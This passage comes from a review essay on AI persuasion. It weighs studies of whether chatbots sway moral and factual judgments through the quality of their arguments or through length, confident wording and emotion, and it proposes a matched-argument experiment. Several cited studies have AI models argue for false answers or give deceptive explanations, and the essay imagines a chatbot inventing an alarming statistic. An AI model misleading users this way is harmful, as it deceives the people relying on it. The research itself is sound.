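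This is much better evidence of lasting influence than the Hong Kong experiment because the two groups started with similar scores, so regression to the mean would have affected both in the same way.

Lyu and colleagues also claim that the persistence shows people internalised the arguments and did not merely comply. These terms come from the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who also described a third process, identification, in which people adopt a view because of their relationship to its source. In *Central and Peripheral Routes*, Petty and colleagues compare their two routes to Kelman's internalisation and identification. Answers that people give alone after two weeks count against compliance, but they could still come from identification, the process most like the peripheral route.

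Memory is another possible explanation, because the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas and people might have remembered their earlier answers or the chatbot's recommendations. I doubt that memory explains all of the utilitarian result, though. Simply approving of more harmful acts would not raise someone's utilitarian score, because a higher score requires approving of harm when it does enough good and rejecting it when it doesn't. After two weeks, that would be easier to do by remembering a principle than by remembering 20 separate answers. But people can remember and apply a principle without having weighed the reasons for it.

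The deontological result has a simpler explanation. Under the method's definition, the deontological answer in all 20 dilemmas is to reject the harmful act, so a person could have raised her score just by getting into the habit of saying no.

The second study gives some reason to suspect this. It randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to no chatbot, then asked about 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Among people who had used the deontological chatbot, those with higher deontological scores tended to be less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. A rule against harming people is a good reason to reject torture, but it's hard to see how the same rule could count against both a ban on guns and the legalisation of assisted dying. Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a preference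 for the status quo. A general readiness to say no would produce the same pattern, and neither explanation requires people to have applied the chatbot's arguments to the policies.

The policy result is also less certain than the change in scores. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the scores, so people with higher deontological scores may have opposed the policies for other reasons. The researchers asked about the policies in the same session, so the result doesn't show that any effect on political opinions lasts.

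### Older readers and counterarguments

These two studies show little about which people an AI influences most. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, compared 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 with 74 adults aged 65 to 83. Participants judged the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem on a six-point scale. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing a counterargument to whichever judgment they had given, read the counterargument aloud and judged the case again. The study had no follow-up, so it measured only the immediate effect.

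About 32 percent of participants reversed their judgment in the switch problem and 37 percent in the bridge problem. The figures were 39 and 41 percent among older adults, and 23 and 32 percent among students. The overall age difference in reversals was not quite significant (p = 0.08), but older adults changed their ratings significantly more in the switch problem. Since nobody judged the cases twice without a counterargument, some of these reversals may have happened anyway.

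In the switch problem, the more confident people were in their first judgment, the less likely they were to reverse it, with the odds falling by about 43 percent for each extra point on a five-point scale. The bridge problem showed a similar but weaker pattern (p = 0.06). In both problems, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. General trust in AI and previous use of a chatbot made no detectable difference.

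The less confident people may have given the reasons as much weight as the more confident people did. Suppose one person is 60 percent sure that Nora should keep Dan's secret and another is 90 percent sure. Both read an argument for telling and give it the same weight, a likelihood ratio of two. The first person's confidence falls to 43 percent, so she changes her answer. The second person's falls to 82 percent, so he keeps his answer, but only because he was more certain to begin with.

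The scale makes this more likely. It had no midpoint, so someone who moved one step from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate" counted as having reversed, while someone who started at "definitely appropriate" had to move three steps. People with little confidence probably gave more answers near the middle, and the analysis of confidence did not adjust for the first rating.

Uncertainty doesn't explain the age difference, however, because the older adults were more confident than the students and still changed their judgments more in the switch problem. Tamura and colleagues suggest that the explanation is cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to save mental effort. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may also have impressed the older adults more, since only 12 percent of them had used a chatbot before, compared with 84 percent of the students. The age difference remained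 after statistical adjustment for previous use, but too few older adults had used a chatbot for the adjustment to rule out this explanation.

The results for cognitive functioning fit better with the idea that some people weighed the reasons less. In the bridge problem, older adults who reversed their judgment had scored lower on nine of ten subtests of an intelligence test. With both age groups analyzed together, people who scored ten IQ points lower had nearly double the odds of a reversal. People with lower scores may have found the argument hard to follow and relied on cues such as its length and orderly structure, or they may have understood it but had more trouble thinking of objections. The pattern didn't appear in the switch problem or among the students, and the team had not preregistered the study, so the study needs repeating.

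Testing a second, flawed version of the counterargument would help separate these explanations. If people with higher scores resisted the flawed version and accepted the sound one, while people with lower scores accepted both, the two groups would differ in how well they weighed the reasons. With only one version, we can't tell whether the high scorers recognized a bad argument or ignored a good one. People who like thinking are also not always harder to persuade. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that Italians with a higher need for cognition reported more change of opinion after weekly conversations with an AI about non-moral topics.

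### Opposite advice from the same adviser

Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions formed by the central route to resist later attack, which an experimenter can test without waiting two weeks. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had trained for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose among five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million people in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers about 6 million. After each cadet's first choice, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and the cadet chose again. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice.

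The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 of the 62 cadets, and 28 of those cadets changed their choices again after the second. The robot and the human had almost the same influence. Sixteen of the 30 finished exactly where they had started, and Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change. That description is misleading, because the cadets made their final choice directly after the second recommendation, and most of the 14 had moved past their starting point toward the second recommendation. Only one cadet finished closer to the first recommendation than at the start.

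These changes were easy to undo, which is some evidence that the cadets had not formed a firm new opinion by weighing reasons. But most of them had leaned towards protecting civilians before they received any advice, so the second recommendation let them return to their original view. We don't know whether they would have returned to it without that recommendation.

The cadets' explanations changed along with their choices. Among those with a robot adviser, the share who mentioned reducing total deaths fell from 49 to 22 percent after the second recommendation, and the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 percent, although the facts of the case had not changed. Very few said they were just following the adviser. Haidt would say they chose first and found reasons afterwards. Alternatively, they may have thought honestly about whichever consideration the adviser had just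 mentioned and forgotten the other.

### Whether good arguments last longer

Lyu and colleagues' first study is the best evidence that a conversation with an AI can change people's moral judgments for weeks. Its two chatbots moved people by almost the same amount (0.83 and 0.84) towards contradictory outlooks. People may still have been responding to the reasons, since philosophers have good arguments for both outlooks. But each chatbot combined its arguments with a consistent position, fluent prose and a lot of personal attention, so we can't tell from the study which of these changed people's minds.

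If Petty and Cacioppo are right, sound and flawed arguments might be about equally persuasive at first, but the effect of the sound ones should fade more slowly over the following weeks among people who had thought about them. If the effect of the flawed arguments lasted just as long, researchers would have to stop treating persistence as a sign that good reasons had persuaded people.

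## Style and content in AI persuasion outside morality

Studies of quiz questions, politics and workplace advice have separated an AI's reasons from the way it presents them more fully than the moral studies have. Many of the questions in these studies also have known answers, so researchers can see whether people move towards the correct answer or only towards whatever the AI recommends.

Some studies change one feature of a text and compare readers' reactions. The rest record what the AI wrote and look for features that correlate with persuasion, which is weaker evidence because AI messages differ in many ways at once. If longer answers persuade more people, the cause could be their length, the extra arguments, or the readers' own interest, since interested people may ask more questions and so receive more text.

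### Length

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers without any gain in accuracy. The users may still have read the explanations closely and been persuaded by an extra reason that seemed good but wasn't.

Length was also the most obvious difference between human and AI persuaders in a large quiz experiment. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions correctly. Some worked alone. The others could chat about each question with another participant or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer, and they paid human partners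 who succeeded. People gave the answer their partner argued for 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent with a human. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the humans wrote 14.

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether length explained Claude's advantage. This method multiplies the estimated difference between Claude and the humans in some feature by how well that feature predicted agreement among people with the same kind of partner. Analyzed alone, length could account for about 6.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage. When the analysis included four other features of the wording, the estimate for length fell to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

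Liu and colleagues infer that wordiness alone is not enough to persuade, but 4.8 points is still more than half of the advantage. The 95 percent interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9 points, so length may explain none of the advantage or nearly all of it. The estimate is probably this imprecise because Claude almost always wrote far more than the humans did, which left few conversations of similar length to compare. People who argue back may also prompt a chatbot to write more, which would hide some of the benefit of length. An experiment that gave Claude a word limit could settle the question.

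### Confidence and difficult words

The only feature that held up in the combined analysis was the use of words such as "completely" and "definitely", which linguists call maximizers. Claude used them more often than the humans did, and people agreed more with partners who used them. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude's advantage may come partly from making extremely confident claims.

Maximizers account for only about 1.4 of the 8 points (interval 0.7 to 2.7). The analysis also counted words regardless of their role in the sentence, so "I completely see why you chose A" would have counted as a confident claim. Claude used fewer hedges like "maybe" than the humans did, but hedging made no detectable difference to agreement. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude but had no reliable overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study.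 If maximizers were the main reason for Claude's success, DeepSeek should have done better.

Claude's messages were also harder to read, at about an American eighth-grade level, while the humans' messages scored between third and fourth grade. Liu and colleagues suggest that sophisticated language may signal expertise. They didn't test whether harder messages won more agreement, though, and people typing quickly in a chat window use short words and sentences anyway. The comparison suggests that fluency doesn't fully explain AI persuasion, since Claude's text was less fluent by these measures.

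Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of tone in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were close in length and reading level, and the researchers used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles.

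People followed the AI more often when it added a neutral explanation to its prediction. Persuasive language did not increase this further, and the extremely persuasive explanations seemed to do slightly worse than the neutral ones. None of the explanations made people's predictions reliably more accurate. Further analysis suggested that this was because much of the extra agreement came on cases where the AI was wrong.

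People responded to having an explanation, but it didn't help them tell good predictions from bad ones. They learned the right answer after every case, which gave them a chance to notice that an emphatic explanation could be wrong. Without that feedback, the forceful tone might have been more persuasive. Someone who asks a chatbot about a promise to an uncle doesn't get that feedback.

### Emotional wording

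Emotional language could help a bad argument by distracting readers from its flaw. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models write four emotional versions of each of 200 fallacious arguments, keeping the reasoning the same. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. A model added a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. Three people labeled each argument with one of five kinds of fallacy or "none".

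They marked about 91 percent of the original arguments as fallacious and about 86 percent of the emotional ones, a relative drop of 5.5 percent. Their score for naming the right fallacy, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell by a relative 14.5 percent. But they found the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average.

The effect on spotting a fallacy is uncertain. A rough calculation that treats each argument as independent gives an interval from almost zero to about 10 percentage points. The models may also have changed some of the reasoning when they rewrote the arguments. In an earlier check, human judges found that the reasoning was preserved in 89 percent of cases. Chen and colleagues then chose the models that preserved it best and dropped the most damaging rewriting style, so the figure was probably higher in the main study. Even so, rewriting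 could have made the flaw less clear in a few arguments, which could explain part of the five-point drop.

People were better at identifying the fallacy when a model added a whole sentence to the argument, as in the ferret example, than when it swapped a few neutral words for loaded ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that an extra sentence leaves the original argument intact and easy to inspect, while loaded words are mixed in with the reasoning. Extra length can therefore help readers who are looking for a flaw, even if it impresses other readers.

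People who reported feeling fear or sadness were worse at identifying fallacies than people who reported no emotion, although the difference for sadness fell just short of significance. They also found the arguments more convincing. Fear may have made people worse at spotting fallacies, but the effect could also run the other way, because someone who misses the flaw in an argument about a danger has more reason to be afraid.

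All the arguments in this study were fallacious, so it can't show how emotional wording changes the effect of argument strength. The emotional wording may have made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, or less willing to call any argument fallacious. The second change would make them miss more fallacies here, but in a study with sound arguments, it would also make them wrongly call fewer of those fallacious.

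### The same claims in different forms

Political persuasion studies often compare ways of presenting a case. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration or on the place of teachers' political opinions in school. Each study had more than 1,800 participants. One group read a general message, and a second read a message tailored to their personal traits and beliefs. A third debated with GPT-4 over six turns. A fourth had a "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 encouraged them to find their own reasons for changing their minds.

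Most versions of the message changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with control groups. Tailoring the message or turning it into a conversation gave no clear advantage over the general message, although the studies were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points. This weakens the case for campaigns to pay for personal data to target their messages.

Argyle and colleagues say their results fit earlier work in which the quality of an argument's content mattered more than tailoring or conversation. But they tried to keep the content the same, so their results can't show that better content would have persuaded more people. They also suggest that the elaboration likelihood model may need revision, because conversation should have made people think harder. However, the model predicts that harder thinking will help only strong arguments, so with a mix of strong and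 weak arguments, average persuasion might not change.

The evidence that the content stayed the same also has a problem. GPT-4o summarised the main argument of each text in one sentence, and a plot of the summaries showed heavy overlap between the four versions. Yet in the motivational interviews, GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments. If summaries of these interviews still looked like summaries of texts full of arguments, the check can't have been sensitive to how much the AI argued. The interviews were also often the least persuasive version, and on immigration they had no reliable effect on attitudes. This may be because people needed to hear some arguments, or because they disliked being interviewed.

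### Arguments compared with bare answers

Comparing arguments with a bare recommendation directly tests whether the arguments add anything. In the footbridge experiment, the recommendation worked just as well without arguments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, made the same comparison with questions about science, logic and probability, and found a large difference.

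In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions and then received advice on five of them. Some students talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes. Others saw only a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" that named one answer as correct. On the first four questions, the advice was either always right or always wrong, and half the students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always recommended the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of students who accepted that answer.

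| Advice on the fifth question | Earlier advice right | Earlier advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67 | 21 |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38 | 48 |
| One-line answer, with feedback | 25 | 6 |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19 | 16 |

Overall, conversations lasting a few minutes persuaded 42 percent of students and bare answers persuaded 17 percent, even though these students had been 95 percent confident in the correct answer on average.

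The result most likely differs from that of the footbridge experiment because the students didn't already have the AI's arguments. Few people could work out why a wrong answer to a physics question might be right, and GPT-4.5 supplied an explanation. This supports the idea that bare moral advice works partly because readers can fill in the reasons. But the conversations also differed from the one-line answers in length, attention and the chance to answer objections, so the students may not have been responding only to the explanations.

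The result also cannot show that the students responded to good arguments. To defend a wrong answer, GPT-4.5 must have claimed something false, drawn a bad inference or left out something important, so a student could weigh every reason it gave and still be misled.

The same pattern appears in judgments of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 human judgments of how plausible the answers to multiple-choice questions were. AI-written rationales for an answer raised its average rating, and rationales against an answer lowered it. People evidently noticed which side a rationale supported, but they could have learned that from a bare statement that the answer was plausible or implausible.

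### Strong and weak emails

Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, varied the strength of an argument in human-written emails. The 232 professionals in their analysis read exchanges at a fictional marketing agency in which one employee asked another for advice. The adviser was either reliable or unreliable, and supported the advice with either data or personal opinion. Half the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" after each email. Participants rated how likely the first employee was to follow the advice, from 0 to 100, before and after reading each exchange.

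These ratings were about 19 points higher for strong arguments than for weak ones, and about 21 points higher for reliable advisers than for unreliable ones. The ChatGPT label lowered them by about 7 points but didn't detectably change the effect of argument strength. Judging from the published statistics, any such change was probably no more than about 7 points.

There are reasons not to expect an effect anywhere near as large as 19 points when a chatbot gives moral advice. The study used only arguments that people in a pilot had rated above 70 or below 30 out of 100, so the weak ones were obviously weak to an ordinary audience. Each participant also saw both kinds, which made the difference easy to notice.

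More importantly, participants predicted what someone else would do. A person might expect a colleague to be persuaded by sales figures but follow a friend's hunch herself. Karabelnicoff and Madsen may have measured people's appreciation of reasons. People showed a similar appreciation in the footbridge and laptop experiments, but it hardly affected their own judgments.

Their strong arguments also contained statistics, as did those in the 1981 exam experiment. A participant could have expected the employee to follow any email with numbers in it.

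### Whether readers weigh the facts

The use of statistics matters for AI persuasion more widely because chatbots can produce so many of them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) linked chatbots' persuasiveness to how densely they pack in information. They also found that methods that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

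One explanation is that readers weigh the facts and find them convincing. Another is that they take a dense paragraph of figures as a sign that the writer is an expert, without considering what the figures show. The loss of accuracy fits both explanations equally well. Suppose a chatbot invents a figure, claiming that a lower speed limit in one city cut road deaths by a third. A reader who can't check this may believe it, see that it is a good reason to lower the limit elsewhere, and change her mind. She has then weighed the argument, even though she was deceived about one of its premises.

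To separate the explanations, a researcher should vary whether the facts are relevant. The chatbot could give some readers figures on deaths and others equally precise figures on how many road signs the city replaced. Both texts should persuade readers who take numbers as a sign of expertise, but the road sign figures should not persuade readers who consider whether the numbers are relevant, even if they believe the figures.

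Jones and colleagues found some evidence that people check content when they know enough. Their first two experiments always opened with a question on which the student was very confident. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with the student on that question, it persuaded the student 84 percent of the time when defending the truth and 57 percent of the time when defending a falsehood. This difference didn't appear when the AI gave only a one-line answer, which suggests students noticed something wrong in the false explanations. It also disappeared on questions where students had little confidence in their own answer.

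The researchers hadn't planned to test this comparison, but it makes sense. A student who understands buoyancy can find the mistake in a false account of why a boat floats, while one who doesn't has to rely on how the account sounds.

Liu and colleagues' quiz supports the same conclusion. People working alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the truth and fell to 55.1 percent when it argued for falsehoods. Honest persuasion removed about 41 percent of the errors, while deception removed about 22 percent of the correct answers. The fall was still larger in percentage points because there were more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. People may have found the false arguments less convincing, or they may have held more firmly to answers they knew.

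Costello and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 talk to people who believed conspiracy theories, and the conversations lastingly reduced their belief. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn against crediting such effects to the quality of the arguments. In the transcripts, some people who resisted said the chatbot was naive and trusted official sources uncritically. Wardle and colleagues argue that such beliefs about what an AI knows and whose side it is on affect how people receive anything it writes.

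Their point holds for conversations like these, but it is less of a problem for an experiment that randomly assigns people strong or weak arguments from the same chatbot. Both groups will include people who think the chatbot is naive and people who think it knows everything, so these opinions shouldn't, on average, explain a difference between the groups. They might still explain why some people respond more to strong arguments than others do.

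### When a cue is fair evidence

Following a cue is sometimes sensible. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis may reasonably trust a doctor who sounds sure more, as long as the doctor sounds less sure when guessing. Psychologists call an adviser well calibrated if her confidence matches her accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated adviser is right about 80 percent of the time when she says she is 80 percent sure.

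A confident tone is evidence that an adviser is right to the extent that the adviser uses it more often when right than when wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right 70 percent of the time, and sounds confident in 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a confident answer is right is 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 88 percent. An answer that doesn't sound confident has only a 25 percent chance of being right. If the chatbot sounded confident in 90 percent of its wrong answers too, an answer would have a 70 percent chance of being right whatever its tone.

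The same test applies to length. When a colleague sends two pages of advice, the effort suggests that she has thought about the problem. A chatbot can write two pages on anything in a few seconds, so the length of its advice is much weaker evidence of thought. People who learned from human writers to treat length as a sign of thought may keep doing so with chatbots.

A recommendation can be good evidence even without arguments if the adviser is usually right. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, the recommendation was worthless as evidence because a random draw decided which answer the partner would support. A quiz taker who knew this should have considered only the arguments. But the quiz takers knew only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful, so some deference was understandable.

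Participants became more careful with experience. Their agreement with Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their agreement with its true ones didn't fall significantly. People who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its later advice. This didn't happen with human partners.

Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people often need outside help to learn this. With feedback, students were far more willing to follow an AI that had been right on four questions than one that had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference. Students in the second experiment, who also had no feedback, did say that an AI with a perfect record made fewer mistakes, so they seem to have noticed some difference, but this didn't affect how readily they followed the AI's advice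 on the last question.

An adviser's good record is evidence that its conclusion is right, but it doesn't make its argument any stronger. Suppose a chatbot with an excellent record on legal questions recommends settling a case and gives a reason that relies on a pun. The client may be wise to settle, because the advice is probably sound, but she would be wrong to give her lawyer the same reason. An experimenter who sees her agree can't call this a failure of reasoning without knowing what she had reason to believe about the chatbot.

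### What could carry over to moral arguments

Tone and length could easily affect how people respond to moral advice too, because their effects don't depend on facts. The word "absolutely" can impress a reader in a sentence about loyalty as well as in one about physics. People who were less sure of their first answer also changed their minds more often in Jones and colleagues' first two experiments and in Tamura and colleagues' trolley study.

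Dense factual content probably matters less. A chatbot can add few facts to the footbridge problem, where the reader already knows who will die. Facts could matter a lot in other moral cases, such as whether to eat meat, where someone may not know how farms treat animals. Even Nora would have reason to care how often people with Dan's kind of epilepsy have seizures after they stop taking their tablets. A chatbot that invented an alarming figure could change her mind about breaking her promise even if its moral reasoning had no flaws.

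Emotional wording is harder to treat as a mere cue in a moral argument. Chen and colleagues point out that fear is justified if your house is on fire. Similarly, a vivid description of Dan drowning may help Nora appreciate how bad that would be, which is part of the reason to tell his brother. The same description would be irrelevant to whether Dan is likely to have a seizure. An experimenter who adds emotional language to a moral argument therefore has to consider whether it also strengthens the argument.

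The results on feedback apply least to moral questions, because people aren't told the correct answer to a moral dilemma. Jones and colleagues discuss earlier research in which people learned whom to trust without feedback, partly by trusting advisers who confidently agreed with them. This method is only as reliable as people's own opinions, and Jones and colleagues prevented it by choosing questions that students got wrong half the time. On moral questions, agreement may be people's main guide to whom to trust. A user who thinks promises hardly matter would come to trust a chatbot that agreed with him, and its confident tone would then influence him more the next time he wanted to break a promise.

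It's less clear whether people would be better at catching bad moral arguments. Most people know more about promises and friendship than about probability, so they may spot a missing consideration in a moral argument more easily than a mistake in physics. But the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were better at resisting false arguments only when they were already confident, and someone who asks a chatbot whether to betray a friend's secret probably isn't confident about the answer.

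## How to vary strength and hold length, fluency and confidence fixed

None of the moral experiments described so far gave people sound and subtly flawed arguments for the same conclusion in matched wording. The closest designs concern facts. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people rated their belief in news headlines after an AI had classified each one as true or false and explained why. An explanation counted as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the classification was right. When a deceptive AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid (a coefficient of −0.35, p = 0.02). If people were following the logic, they should also have believed a true headline more when the AI gave an invalid explanation for calling it false, but that coefficient was negative too (−0.31,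 p = 0.13). Invalid explanations may have made people doubt the headline regardless of how the AI had classified it.

*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports that AI advice on health claims changed beliefs about as much with a bad explanation as with none. More plausible explanations changed beliefs more on average, but the difference was much smaller than the effect of getting any AI advice at all. A test with moral arguments therefore has to be able to detect a small effect of argument strength, and it needs a group that reads only a recommendation.

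### Cases and arguments

The experimenter should start with moral cases on which many people are unsure. To find them, she can ask a separate group for judgments from 0 to 100 and keep the cases where many answers fall between, say, 25 and 75. This would probably rule out the story of Julie and Mark. An average near the middle of the scale isn't enough, because half the participants might be certain of one answer and half of the other, and then few would change their judgments whatever they read.

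In one invented case, Maya has promised her dying grandmother that she will burn the grandmother's diaries unread. The rest of the family now wants to keep them. The experimenter writes a strong and a flawed argument for each side.

| Version | Maya should burn the diaries | Maya should keep the diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Maya gave her word. The family will still have her grandmother's letters, which cover the same years. Burning the diaries would cost them little, so she should do it. | Her grandmother wanted the promise only so that a jealous sister would never read the diaries. The sister has since died. The promise has served its purpose, so Maya should keep them. |
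| Flawed | Maya gave her word. The family will still have her grandmother's letters, which cover the earlier years. Burning the diaries would cost them little, so she should do it. | Her grandmother wanted the promise only so that a jealous sister would never read the diaries. The sister has since moved. The promise has served its purpose, so Maya should keep them. |

A reader can accept every fact in the flawed versions and still see that the conclusion doesn't follow, because letters from earlier years can't replace the diaries, and a sister who has moved can still visit and read them. Participants would need to know that Maya gave the chatbot these details, so that they don't wonder where it got them. The versions still don't match perfectly, since "died" is a sadder word than "moved".

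Other cases should have other kinds of flaw, such as the ambiguous word and the omitted objection in the arguments about Nora. The experimenter also needs many pairs of arguments. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, point out that when a single example represents each category, researchers can mistake its quirks for an effect of the category. They describe studies of whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults. Most used one child and one adult, and the studies contradicted each other. When Wells and two colleagues used 42 witnesses from three age groups, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. The Julie and Mark experiments had the same weakness because they compared one strong argument with one weak one, and recruiting more students could not fix that.

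### Rewriting the arguments to match

Most flaws are harder to repair than Maya's. To remove the pun on "safe" from the argument about Nora, a writer has to replace whole sentences, and the new ones may be longer or smoother. The experimenter can ask a language model to bring all the versions to the same length, readability and amount of hedging, but models also make changes that nobody requested.

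In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several models to improve argumentative texts. The models shortened student essays by between 5 and 37 percent but lengthened very short arguments by about 40 percent. They used longer words, merged sentences and made the tone of English texts more negative. The larger models made the texts harder to read, while the smaller ones made them easier. Newer models probably keep to a word limit better than these did. Still, an experimenter who had a model polish only the weak arguments would be comparing edited text with unedited text.

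A method from research on reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human preferences, offers a partial solution. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews, changing only one feature, but it also corrected typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore mixed the effect of the feature with the effect of better spelling. So they had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the original feature, and compared the two rewrites, which both had clean spelling.

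To test this, they added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and measured how much the opening vowel affected the score. It should have almost no effect. With a single rewrite, the vowel seemed to lower the score, and the error grew as they added typos. With two rewrites, the estimate stayed close to zero. An experimenter could likewise have a model repair the flaw in an argument, then have it put the flaw back, and show participants only the two rewritten texts.

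Reber and colleagues' method assumes that the model's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, but a model might write less fluently when it argues badly on purpose. The method also assumes that these changes affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. But polish might help weak arguments more than strong ones by distracting readers from the flaw, in which case the comparison would measure the effect of strength only for polished texts. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, so it may not work as well with human readers.

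A model asked to improve only the style may also repair the reasoning. Changing "earlier years" to "same years", for example, would remove the flaw being studied. The philosophers who approved the flaws therefore have to inspect the final texts. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) likewise recommends checking that each kind of rewrite changes only what it should, and suggests human annotators as one way to do this.

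Researchers can try to correct for leftover differences statistically. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adjusts for confounding features, which are features other than the one under study that affect the outcome, such as the length of a candidate's biography. The adjustment needs a numerical description of each text, and Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* why this makes it difficult. A description detailed enough to capture tone and wording also reveals which texts are strong, so no weak text has a strong counterpart with the same description. A cruder description leaves comparable texts but misses some of the differences. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a similar trade-off.

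Feldman and colleagues propose removing information about the feature of interest from the description before adjusting, which markedly reduced the error in their simulations. But they worked with features that a program could measure inside a language model, and there is no comparable measure of argument strength. For now, adjustment can therefore supplement careful matching but not replace it.

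### Checking the match

Blind raters should confirm that the versions differ in strength and are alike in everything else. The experimenter should ask one panel about strength and another about fluency and confidence, because a rater who has just noticed that an argument is weak may also call its style poor. In the exam experiment, strong arguments made the speaker seem better qualified. Each rater on the second panel should see only one version of each argument.

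A statistically insignificant difference in fluency ratings doesn't show that the two versions match. With only ten raters, almost any difference would fail to reach significance. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a difference she can tolerate and collect enough ratings to show that the real difference is smaller.

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) show how to check whether a rewrite has changed the cue and kept the content. They had GPT-4o rephrase arguments to evoke more or less emotion while keeping the content the same. Crowdworkers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals and rated their similarity at 4.5 out of 5 on average, and readers in the main study found that the emotional intensity had changed as intended. But a rating of 4 allowed minor differences in content, and raters might well consider the difference between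 "the same years" and "the earlier years" minor. When a single phrase can create or remove the flaw, raters have to compare the texts premise by premise.

Language models can count words and hedges reliably, but using them to judge strength is risky. The 11 models Chen and Eger tested predicted people's judgments of convincingness at best slightly better than chance. Models' judgments may also depend on things other than strength. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), models tried to persuade each other. They succeeded 65.8 percent of the time with their real reasoning and 70.9 percent when the researchers replaced it with a conclusion repeated to the same length. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that a casually worded objection without any reasoning could sway models more than a fully reasoned one. Newer models may be better, but an experimenter would have to check their judgments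 against those of human experts before relying on them.

### When a better argument reads better

Some differences in style come from an argument's strength. A sound argument is often easier to read because each sentence prepares the reader for the next, and a reader may stumble over "the earlier years" because it doesn't lead to the conclusion. If the experimenter made the strong version clumsier until both felt equally easy, she would be adding a cue against it. She should instead match features that don't depend on the reasoning, such as the length of words and sentences. She can also have raters judge the sentences one at a time in random order. If the two versions' sentences are equally easy on their own, any remaining difference in ease between the full arguments comes from how the sentences fit together, which is part of what makes an argument strong.

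Another option is to give everyone the same argument, word for word, and vary the facts of the case. Suppose the chatbot argues that the family would lose little if the diaries were burned, because they would still have the letters. Beforehand, half the participants read that the letters cover the same years as the diaries, and the other half read that the letters stop before the diaries begin. The argument is strong for the first group and weak for the second.

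This removes all differences in style, but the facts about the letters could also change how people respond to any advice to burn the diaries. To correct for this, the experimenter has to give a bare recommendation with each description to separate groups, and subtract the difference between their responses. This takes about four times as many participants for the same precision. The method also works only for flaws that a reader can find by checking the argument against the case, so it can't test the pun on "safe".

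### The groups

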